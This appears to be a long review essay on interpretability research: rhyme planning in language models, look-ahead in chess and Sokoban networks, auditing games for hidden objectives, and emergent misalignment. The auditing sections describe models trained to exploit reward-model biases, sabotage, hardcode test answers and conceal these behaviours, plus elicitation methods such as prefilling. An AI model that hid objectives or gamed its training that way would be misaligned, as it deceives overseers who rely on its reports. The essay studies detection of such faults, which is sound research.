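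Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports a fuller test on four models with up to 2.6B weights, in which the models wrote a whole line after the injection at the line break. In one set of runs on Gemma 2 2B, the injected word, "around", became the first word in 703 of 720 lines. A typical line was "Around the town, she went about." The injection changed the first word but didn't redirect the rhyme, as one would expect of a model that uses the line break only to choose its next word, and this makes Claude's "wet and green" look more impressive.

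A simple count would have hidden this, because the number of lines ending in the injected rhyme rose from 21 to 38. Some of those lines only repeated "around" at the end, and the number of rhyming lines that didn't contain the injected word at all fell from 17 to 0. Jacopin did this recount after seeing the results, but had registered the main criteria beforehand, and the test failed by those too.

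Jacopin's features might have been the wrong ones, so the last test on Gemma 2 2B didn't use features. Instead, Jacopin replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem that differed only in its rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that could easily be chance. Jacopin describes the plan as "not recovered" in these models and doesn't claim to have refuted it in Claude, which is much larger. That caution seems right, since Ma and Rui also found no effect at the line break in Gemma-3-12B but found a large one in the 27B model.

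### What survives

The result for Claude 3.5 Haiku still stands, partly because nobody outside Anthropic can repeat it on the same model. Anthropic has repeated it on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) used a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in text and can turn the text back into activations. At the line break after "grab it", the NLA's description of the model's activations repeatedly mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, turned it back into activations, and steered the model towards them. Strong enough steering changed the rhyme about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Some of the lines were odd, such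 as one that ended "a mouse in a house of a cat".

This experiment adds a second model and a different method. But Opus 4.6's unedited line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", was the exact line Anthropic and TIME had published in March 2025, so the model may well have seen the poem in training. If so, the rabbit at the line break could be a memory of the next line, and the experiment would provide little evidence about how Claude writes new lines. An unpublished couplet would have been a much better choice.

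Researchers outside Anthropic have confirmed that some models store the rhyme at the line break and use it from there. Two groups found this in Gemma-3-27B, using both steering and patching, but it does not hold in most of the open models tested. There is also good evidence that models can plan one word ahead, as when they choose "an" because the next word will be "accountant". The most interesting part of the original claim is that a model picks a *particular* rhyming word before the line begins and then writes towards it. The evidence for this still comes mainly from Anthropic's experiments with Claude.

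Gemma-3-27B would be a good model for testing that part because anyone can download it. Researchers could take a few hundred unpublished first lines and try to replace one planned word with a rhyming one, such as "rabbit" with "habit". They should fix the layer, strength and scoring beforehand. If the line break encodes only the rhyme sound, the swap should have no more effect than a random change of the same size. If it encodes a specific word, the new word should appear at the end of the line. If that word also influences the words leading up to it, a second model given only the middle of the line should be able to predict it.

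Such a swap could still work by inserting a plan that Gemma wouldn't normally make, a concern Ma and Rui raise about their own patching. To test for this, researchers can erase the rhyme information at the line break while Gemma writes normally and see whether it rhymes less often.

Anthropic could publish forecasts of Claude's rhymes. For a few hundred new poems, it could record the planned word it finds at the line break, or note that it found none, before letting Claude finish the poem. The baseline would be another language model that guesses the rhyme from the first line alone.

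## Look-ahead in networks that play chess and Sokoban

A chess puzzle usually has only one winning line, which a chess engine can find without using the network under study. Researchers therefore know which future moves to look for before they examine the network. They can't specify in advance which rhyme a language model should be planning, because a couplet can have several good endings.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. They used only the policy network, which assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. Even without search, it plays far better than most amateurs. It might do this by recognising patterns, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, or by looking ahead to what will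 happen after a move.

The network is a transformer that keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, much as a language model does for each token. It scores a move using only the final activations on the squares where the piece starts and lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that it might also store future moves on the squares those moves involve. They say they based this guess on the architecture, but they published it together with the results.

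### Three kinds of evidence

In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. They count each side's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third. If Leela looks ahead, the activations on h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

They tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they found a small change to the position, such as an extra pawn, that made Leela stop choosing the winning move but hardly affected a weaker network. They then patched activations from the changed position into Leela's run on the original, one square and one layer at a time. In layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the changed square and the landing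 square of the first move, the most influential square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

Jenner and colleagues next looked for attention heads that carry this information. They singled out one of the 360 heads, L12H12, which often copied information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first, where it is needed to choose a move. They then set that link, one of about 1.5 million attention values in the network, to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect.

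Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, such as a knight or a rook. Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information out of its landing square. This reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles that continued beyond that move. Doing the same to the heads for other pieces had little effect, so the reduction wasn't just due to a general weakening of the network.

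Finally, they trained a probe to find where the third move would land. It gives each square y the score

(U h_y) · (V h_t)

where h_y is the activations on that square, h_t is the activations on the first move's landing square, and U and V are learned matrices. The highest score was right 92% of the time. Probes trained on a copy of Leela with random weights managed only 15%.

### How the choice of puzzles limits the claim

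Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess and kept 22,500. They discarded puzzles in which the weaker network could easily find at least one of the player's moves, since Leela might solve those by pattern recognition. They also required that Leela give each of the player's correct moves a probability of at least 50% and that the opponent's reply be fairly obvious.

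The filter is a sensible way to find look-ahead if it exists, and they didn't adjust it to improve the interpretability results. But the results show only that Leela looks ahead in some hard positions that it gets right, which is all they claim, and tell us little about how Leela chooses most of its moves. The filter also helps explain the 92% accuracy, because nobody could predict the third move so well if the opponent had several good replies.

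The filter also raised the share of puzzles in which the first two moves land on the same square, from 47% to 83%. This usually happens because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it, so the averages mostly describe sacrifices. In puzzles where the two squares differ, the results were weaker, and the special link in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other links combined.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) groups puzzles by which moves land on the same square. Attention head L12H12 was most important when the first two moves landed on the same square and the third landed elsewhere. When all three squares were different, no single head mattered much. L12H12 also mattered more in puzzles that ended in checkmate.

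Cruz extended the tests to longer lines. Patching the landing square of the fifth move affected Leela's choice in most types of puzzle. A probe also found the seventh move's square more often than a probe on a random network did, though its accuracy was low. Seven moves, counting both sides, seems to be close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

A player who compares options should also consider lines they don't choose. Cruz found 609 puzzles in which Leela divided its probability about equally between two first moves. Disrupting the landing square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line. This is a good test because disrupting a later move's square shouldn't matter if Leela evaluates first moves without considering what follows.

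Still, Cruz acknowledges that these experiments can't settle whether Leela is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. A network that had seen thousands of similar knight sacrifices might learn to check h4 without working through the moves. Cruz suggests testing positions unlike the training data, or chess with slightly different rules. The first test seems more useful, because Leela's weights encode how pieces move under the normal rules, so even if Leela does plan, it would plan the wrong moves under new ones.

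### Correct moves that disappear in the last layers

Jenner and colleagues' filter also removed every puzzle that Leela got wrong. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined those puzzles in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They adapted the logit lens, which shows what a network would output if its later layers contributed nothing. Using nearly the same filter, they found 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which the lens gave the winning move at an earlier layer but the final output was a different move, compared with 23,601 puzzles that passed the filter and that Leela solved. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles ended in checkmate.

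Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three tests to check whether look-ahead had failed in these puzzles and the earlier layer had found the right move by chance. The landing square of the third move was again unusually important, and so was the single link in L12H12. A probe found the third move's square in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. The look-ahead was still running, but something later in the network overrode it.

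They think the cause is a learned preference for safe play. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and Leela usually chose a quiet move instead, which is probably a good habit in most games. They steered the activations near the end of the network to make Leela put less weight on the opponent's threats. With a steering strength chosen on a different set of puzzles, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten ones.

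This is good evidence that the preference matters, but the steering may have done more than uncover answers that Leela had already found. On a general set of puzzles, the steered network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Sacrifices win a lot of puzzles, so making Leela more aggressive would help even where there was no earlier answer to recover.

The training objective doesn't seem to be the cause. Leela's policy network learns to match the moves that the full engine explores most during its search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93% of its visits went to the winning move, so the network was wrong by the standard used to train it.

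Jenner and colleagues described the mechanism correctly, but anyone who used their description to predict that Leela would play every winning move it found would have been wrong in thousands of puzzles. Predicting the move also requires knowing what else affects the output and which influence will be strongest. This is a problem for any claim to have found "the circuit" for a behaviour, especially if the researchers studied only cases where the behaviour occurred.

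Researchers could test the fuller account in the same way, by taking new puzzles in which the look-ahead is equally clear and predicting which ones Leela will get wrong from how strongly its last layers favour safety. The baseline should be a prediction based only on whether the winning line involves a sacrifice. That baseline might do quite well, since 57% of the forgotten puzzles in the general set involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved puzzles.

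### From behaviour to plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network to play Sokoban by rewarding it for progress, without giving it a model of the game's rules or a search procedure. A recurrent network carries activations over from one step to the next.

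Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. A planner should cope with new levels, learn from fairly little data, and do better with more time to compute. To test the last criterion, they made the network wait for up to ten steps before its first move. It solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, whereas a simpler recurrent network didn't improve. This suggests planning, but a collection of rules of thumb might also give better answers if it ran for a few more steps.

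If the network does plan, it should represent its later moves, improve them while it waits, and act differently if someone changes them. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested all three predictions on a network of the same design. They proposed that for each square the network would represent the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next be pushed off it, or "never" if that would not happen. Linear probes predicted both much more accurately from the network's activations than from the picture of the board, and the probes' predictions from the activations improved during five steps of forced waiting.

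Then they edited the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long route, and added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations on the short route. They also added a direction pointing the player, or a box, down the long one. An edit succeeded only if the network solved the level by the long route:

| What the edit redirected | Success with the probe's directions | Success with random directions |
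|---|---|---|
| The player | 90–99%, depending on the layer | 28–34% |
| A box | 56–81%, depending on the layer | 4–32% |

The random directions are an important control because they sent the player the long way about 30% of the time. In the third layer, the intervention succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random directions, so a single success is only about 3.6 times as likely as it would be if any push of that size worked equally well. Repeated successes are much stronger evidence, but the 200 levels of each type came from 25 designs, reflected and rotated, so they are not 200 independent tests.

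This is better evidence than a description of the activations. Someone who searched the network for patterns that resemble routes would probably find some, whether or not it planned, because its activations have to reflect the layout of the board. Here, behaviour reported in 2019 gave researchers reason to expect a plan before anyone had found one inside the network. Bush and colleagues then had to say what the plan would consist of and what would happen if they changed it. Rules of thumb could explain why waiting helps, but they give little reason to expect that marking a few squares "never" would make the network take a longer route and still finish the level.

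### Testing the details of the plan

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports similar tests on standard hard levels. A probe predicted more than 90% of box pushes 50 steps in advance. Changing the activations it read redirected the box 49% of the time on average, or 82.5% if any of the three other directions counted as a success. A probe for the player's direction also predicted well, but changing the activations it read had the intended effect only 7% of the time.

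That seems to contradict Bush and colleagues, who could redirect the player almost every time. The results probably differ because the player's route matters only when the player isn't pushing a box. Bush and colleagues built levels in which the player first had to walk to the boxes, whereas the hard levels included many steps where the plan for the box decided the next move.

The network in the 2024 study sometimes walked in a circle before touching any box, even though every step carried a small penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that circling gave it time to improve its plan. They retrained it with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty, and standing still replaced much of the walking. In another test, making the original network wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. This result is more convincing, because a network that circled aimlessly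 might also have learned to stand still for the smaller penalty.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that they could read the plan without a probe. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of activations laid over the board. In some channels, a high value on a square means that a box there will move in a particular direction. Editing the box channels redirected the network 86% of the time, only slightly more often than editing through the earlier probe. Editing the player's channels redirected it 53% of the time, compared with 21% through the probe under the same lenient scoring.

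By reading the channels directly, they also worked out from the weights how the network builds a plan. The network extends paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative values that spread back along a blocked path and erase it. When two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. The 2024 study looked for a mechanism that compares plans but found none, probably because of where the researchers looked.

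On this account, the network normally prefers short routes only because they tend to connect first, so it should choose a long route that has a head start. Taufeeque and colleagues set up a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares and filled in all but the last two squares of each. The network took the longer one. When they left three squares of the long route unfinished and two of the short one, it took the short one. An observer who had only watched the network play would probably have predicted the short route both times. They tested only one level, however, and repeating the test on a few hundred would be easy.

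The researchers also used this account to fix a failure in the network. The 2024 study had found that the network failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15, however long it waited. The later study found that the path's activations faded before the two ends could meet. Multiplying the weights that maintain the path by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags up to 25 × 25. The researchers also tried other ways of scaling the weights, which worked less well, so some of this success came from trial and error. A larger multiplier could also trap the network in a bad plan.

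They found the same kinds of channels and path-extending weights in four more networks trained from different random starting points. But they can't explain when the network switches from one box to another. Moving the player one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle sometimes makes it choose a different plan, for no reason they can find.

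## Finding hidden objectives in audits

The researchers who studied chess and Sokoban both chose what to look for inside a network and judged whether they had found it. An auditing game separates these jobs. One team trains a fault into a model, and auditors try to find it. The auditors aren't told what the fault is, so they can't tailor their explanation to it. The first team can then check their report against the fault it trained in.

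Ordinary audits lack that check. As Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* pointed out in July 2025, nobody has a full list of a real model's faults, so nobody can tell how many an audit missed. An auditing game also lets researchers compare tools by counting how often auditors win with and without each one.

An auditing test should include some harmless models, or an auditor could succeed by always reporting a problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a human and an automated agent examine three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones. Together they identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models. Flipping a coin for each model would give that result one time in 32. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did.

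### A model that exploits its own training

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game with a hidden fault. It involved reward models, networks that score a chatbot's responses during training in place of human raters. Their scores contain errors that a chatbot can learn to exploit. The researchers wanted a chatbot that would exploit these errors deliberately without disclosing it.

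Marks and colleagues started with Claude Haiku 3.5. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the model was first trained on invented documents about a study, supposedly from Oxford, that listed 52 biases shared by all reward models. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Marks and colleagues then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal this. The invented study included a motive for concealment. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of the listed biases was that reward models give extremely low scores to responses that admit to flaws in this kind of training.

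Holding back a few biases tested whether the model had an objective or just a collection of habits. A model with only habits would not be expected to exploit biases it had read about but never practised exploiting. In their replication on Llama 3.3 70B, Sheshadri and colleagues found that the model exploited the five biases they had held back.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which four human teams had to discover why a model put chocolate in strange places, not just notice that it did. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth team failed, and it could only send the model prompts and read its answers.

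### What the winning teams needed

The losing team lacked both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell from its failure which one it needed. Later work suggests it was the data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier successes at this game relied crucially on access to the training data. They reran the game with AI agents as auditors. Agents that could search only the first-stage documents often tried a query like "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately. They did better than agents with all the training data, which mostly searched the later stages because they expected the fault to come from there.

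Prompting could also have contributed. Marks and colleagues sometimes got the model to reveal the biases by having it write the user's next message, or by having it continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person. Sheshadri and colleagues report that these methods worked in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively. At 11.4%, an auditor who drew twenty samples would have about a 91% chance (1 − 0.886²⁰) of seeing at least one mention of the biases, but might not recognise it without already knowing the answer. In the replication, both methods worked before the model's final training in concealment and almost never afterwards.

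The contribution of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is harder to assess because the SAE that Marks and colleagues used had learned its features partly from the invented documents. Anthropic later found that AI auditors could succeed with an SAE like this but failed with one trained on data that excluded the documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that an SAE may therefore work as a complicated way of searching the training data. Such a search can still help an auditor, but its success is much weaker evidence that anyone had read the objective from the model's activations.

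Sheshadri and colleagues tried an ordinary SAE on their replication. Among the 20 most active features, they found one that activated when the model recommended films for no reason, put a country's population in brackets, or used pointless decimals. It also activated on the invented documents. But the same feature responded to chemistry terms, and the researchers already knew what they were looking for. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

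### Automated auditors

A human team can play each game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Anthropic's 2025 agents were meant to solve this problem. The investigator agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It won the game from Marks and colleagues 13% of the time. It often fixated on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Four independent attempts at 13% would include at least one win about 43% of the time, but a person or program would then have to recognise which attempt was right.

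Anthropic reported that interpretability and searching the training data were both key to winning. However, the researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so its score may not carry over to other games. A different agent, which mainly held hundreds of probing conversations with each model, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours without examining the models' internals, though a person still had to read its transcripts.

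### Secrets that a model will give away

A "black-box" method uses only a model's inputs and outputs, while a "white-box" method uses its activations or weights. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on three kinds of secret. One set of models gave hints about a secret word but would not say it. Another model followed instructions hidden in a simple code. The remaining models each gave advice that assumed the user was a man or a woman, but denied knowing the user's gender. The auditor was a small language model, given the kind of secret to look for.

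The best black-box method was prefilling, which makes a model begin its answer with words like "My secret is". Prefilling and a variant in which the model writes as the user each succeeded more than 90% of the time on the coded instructions and on gender, though guessing would get gender right half the time. SAEs and the logit lens also helped the auditor, but less. Cywiński and colleagues think this is because a model can refuse a direct question without representing the secret in its activations, which leaves little for these methods to find.

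Nearly every method failed to reveal the secret word when the auditor asked for it directly. Prefilling worked noticeably better when the researchers also asked for the word in another language, probably because training had suppressed only the English word.

As a control, the researchers also took the same readings from the original model, which had no secret. Those readings didn't help the auditor, except on the coded instructions, which the original model could partly decode. So the white-box methods did detect what training had added, though they weren't the best way to uncover it.

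### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as part of its prompt and answer questions about them in plain English. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples of tasks such as judging from the activations whether a film review was positive, or predicting nearby words. None of the examples came from a model with a planted secret.

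They then tested the oracles on the same three kinds of secret. The oracles identified the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On the coded instructions, they scored 59%, compared with 52%. They matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three tasks. The exception was presumably the coded instructions, on which prefilling had scored above 90%.

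An oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, in which case an auditor could just read the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this a text-inversion confound. Karvonen and colleagues tested for it with models that had learned facts about 100 fictional people. The prompt contained only a name, and the oracle had to state facts such as the person's favourite food. Oracles for the open models got about 14% right, compared with about 5% for models without the oracle training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%. The answers weren't in the text, so reconstructing it can't explain the improvement.

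Even so, an auditor who trusted the answers of an oracle that scores 14% would be badly misled. Karvonen and colleagues say that their oracles often guess wrong and usually give an answer even when they have little information. They also found that simple prompting was good at detecting when a model had made something up, so an oracle may not be worth using for that.

### AuditBench

Each of these studies used only a few kinds of planted fault. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to cover 14 behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations, and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B using either example conversations or invented documents that described the behaviour. They then used two kinds of training to teach each version to hide its behaviour, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. They report that the stricter kind, which penalised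 confessions directly, cut the confession rate of the document-trained models from about 51% to about 2%.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It made 16 attempts per model and could submit ten guesses each time. The three best tools were all black-box, and each used a helper model to write a varied set of prompts:

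| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

White-box tools did best on the document-trained models with the milder concealment training, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Plain-text continuation with a helper reached 86.6% on the same models. With the stricter concealment training, the agent did slightly worse on average with white-box tools than with chat alone. Steering towards honesty was harmful overall because it made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

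The helper model makes the comparison a little unfair, because without it the same three black-box methods scored 34.5–35.0%, no better than chatting. But Sheshadri and colleagues also put a lot of work into the white-box tools, for example by filtering out incoherent SAE features before the agent saw them. It seems more likely that the agent was bad at using most tools than that only the white-box ones lacked support. On a model that cheated at impossible coding problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests, the SAE showed features about the format of programming competitions. Despite this good clue, the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

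SAEs did help considerably in one case. The agent found a model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, but in 8 of 16 with an SAE that showed features about AI governance. However, activation oracles succeeded 14 times and prefilling with a helper 15 times, so this is weaker evidence for SAEs than if nothing else had worked.

The success rates also depend on how easy the behaviours are to guess. Flattering the user, for example, is an obvious behaviour to include in a list of ten suspicions about a chatbot. A useful control would be an agent that submits ten guesses without talking to the model. On the hardest group of models, which learned from example conversations and had the stricter concealment training, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the best black-box methods were also largely ineffective.

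### Descriptions that nobody asked for

With an activation oracle, the auditor has to think of the right question. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), the tool that mentioned rabbits at the line break, writes a description without one. Its two parts, a verbalizer V that turns an activation h into text and a reconstructor R that reverses this, both start as copies of the model under study. Training them together reduces

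L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

which is the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstructed one. The NLAs in the 2026 study accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the game from Marks and colleagues, but trained the NLA and a new SAE only on generic text, without the invented documents. Agents with an NLA and no access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time. Without an NLA, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions of the response, and found phrases about known reward-model biases. SAEs didn't reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not for the idea that connected them.

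This is the best result for white-box methods in any of these games, because the auditors couldn't find the answer in the data and the baselines nearly always failed. But the agents with NLAs still lost at least 85% of the time. NLAs also raised the win rate of agents that had all the training data. Agents that could search only the first-stage documents did well by searching alone, and NLAs added nothing for them.

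The winning information may also have come from the verbalizer's own weights instead of the activations. The verbalizer began as a copy of the faulty model, so its weights already contained the Oxford study. Training it to describe activations could have made it less likely to conceal this, and it might then have mentioned reward models whatever activations it received. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the training as bringing out the model's latent knowledge. However, NLAs for a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. The layer shouldn't matter so much if the verbalizer were drawing only on its weights. A more direct test would be to give the same verbalizer activations from the original Haiku 3.5, which wasn't trained on text about the study, and count how often it still mentions reward models.

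### How often the descriptions are wrong

NLA descriptions often contain made-up details. In the rabbit experiment, one description included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the input, since those can be compared with the text. They found false claims "at a substantial rate", which stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations. For a passage on Korean history, a description might give the right subject but include a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several nearby words were also more likely to be true.

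This gives auditors some useful rules of thumb, but only for claims about the text. They care more about claims such as "the model suspects a test", which they can't check against any text.

Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a sentence can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still describe it falsely. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "cat" for every activation about dogs and "dog" for every activation about cats. If the reconstructor learned to swap them back, reconstruction could be perfect even though every description was wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for secret codes and found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. This is good evidence against a code hidden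 in the exact wording, but these tests wouldn't detect the swapped animals, because "dog" would become "chien" and the reconstructor could still map "chien" to a cat activation.

The swap is an extreme example, and it is unlikely because both parts of the NLA first learn from sensible summaries. But smaller errors of the same kind could easily survive training. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that people still judge NLAs mainly by reconstruction, although the inventors of NLAs warned that it doesn't require the descriptions to be true.

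Newer versions have made some progress in limiting false claims. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained the verbalizer against the whole range of activations that would fit a description, instead of a single reconstruction. On three families of open models, this limited the growth of made-up claims while keeping the descriptions useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims with several changes, such as letting the NLA read more than one layer. They also found that an NLA improves at all the auditing tasks early in training but can get worse at some of them if training runs long. People who train NLAs for audits should therefore use auditing tests, not the reconstruction score, to decide when to stop.

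### Are planted faults too easy to find?

A common objection to auditing games is that planted faults are unlike natural ones. Researchers usually plant a fault through brief training on a single topic, which can leave obvious traces in the activations. A fault that develops over months of training on many topics might be more spread out and harder to find.

Cywiński and colleagues ran into this problem in an earlier draft, where they had trained the secret-word and gender models without mixing in unrelated conversations. The models' activations became biased towards their secrets, which made white-box methods "unrealistically effective" at finding the secret word. In the final version, they added at least ten times as much unrelated data.

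One reply is that researchers can make planted faults harder to find, as this example shows, and that an auditing game with a known answer is still better than an audit nobody can score. Variety also helps, because people are warned before they rely on a tool that works on only one of AuditBench's four kinds of training. This reply is good, but it doesn't establish which kind of planted fault is most like a natural one.

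The objection also applies to black-box methods, since artificial training can help them too. Having a model continue plain text works very well on models that learned their fault from plain-text documents, but there is no reason to expect a natural fault to be as easy to find this way. Results from the games could therefore be misleading about which tools are best, as well as about how good they are.

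*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tested three of the tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. An automated system searched models' responses for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompts to see what made it more or less common. In one case, a Gemma model made a coding mistake that seemed to come from misleading parameter names. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the mistake. Another agent then predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It could read the original transcript and, in some conditions, use an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE.

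The researchers picked these tools because each had helped in earlier auditing games, but none of them beat reading the transcript. This held for two target models and three families of predicting agents, even when the researchers tried to get the agents to use the tools better. The tools sometimes helped. For the coding mistake, the NLA's output described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which pointed to the parameter names. At other times the tools missed the cause or suggested a wrong one. Their output usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never whether one had caused the other.

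This is fairly strong evidence that a tool that works in auditing games may not also explain ordinary behaviour. It is weaker evidence about hidden objectives, because these models weren't hiding anything and the transcript usually already contained the important facts. Karvonen and colleagues add that most of the behaviours were simple, and that more sophisticated ones might have clearer representations that the tools could read.

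A better test would use natural faults whose causes the developers later discovered. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and Anthropic traced this to badly translated training data. A company could save such models before repairing them and give them to auditors who haven't heard the explanation, along with some models that have no known fault. Half the auditors would get the white-box tools and the other half a good set of prompts, with the same amount of time for both groups.

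## Predicting how fine-tuning will change a model

Auditors look for faults after training has produced them, but developers would rather know in advance. This is difficult because training can change a model in ways that nobody expects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The examples were about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that training GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance also caused this effect. When they asked the model for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

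Interpretability played no part in the discovery of emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident, as Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recount in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, and they studied it through the models' answers. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) presents its research as a study of why a known effect happens. The first explanations were therefore fitted to a result that was already known, and the harder test is whether they have predicted anything since.

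### The toxic persona

Wang and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning strengthens something the model learned during pretraining. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations, then compared how active each feature was on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had increased the most and steered the model with each one.

The feature with the strongest effect responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Several other strong features were related to sarcasm. A malicious or sarcastic character is more likely than a helpful one to give bad advice, so the model may fit the training data by becoming more like that character, and pick up the character's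 other bad habits as a result.

Anyone who tests 1,000 features by steering with them and keeps the most harmful ones will end up with features that cause harm. The increase in the toxic feature also perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones, but Wang and colleagues had used some of those models to find the feature.

In models trained on a mix of good and bad data, the toxic feature increased substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, although these models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Models began to misbehave when bad examples made up 25% of the data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature also increased in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the same test but was more deceptive.

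The feature therefore detected something the test missed. But nobody showed that the models with 5% bad data were dangerous, so the feature may only have revealed that the data contained some bad examples. A person who read 100 random examples from such a dataset would have a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of seeing at least one of them, but might not recognise it because the health advice was only subtly wrong.

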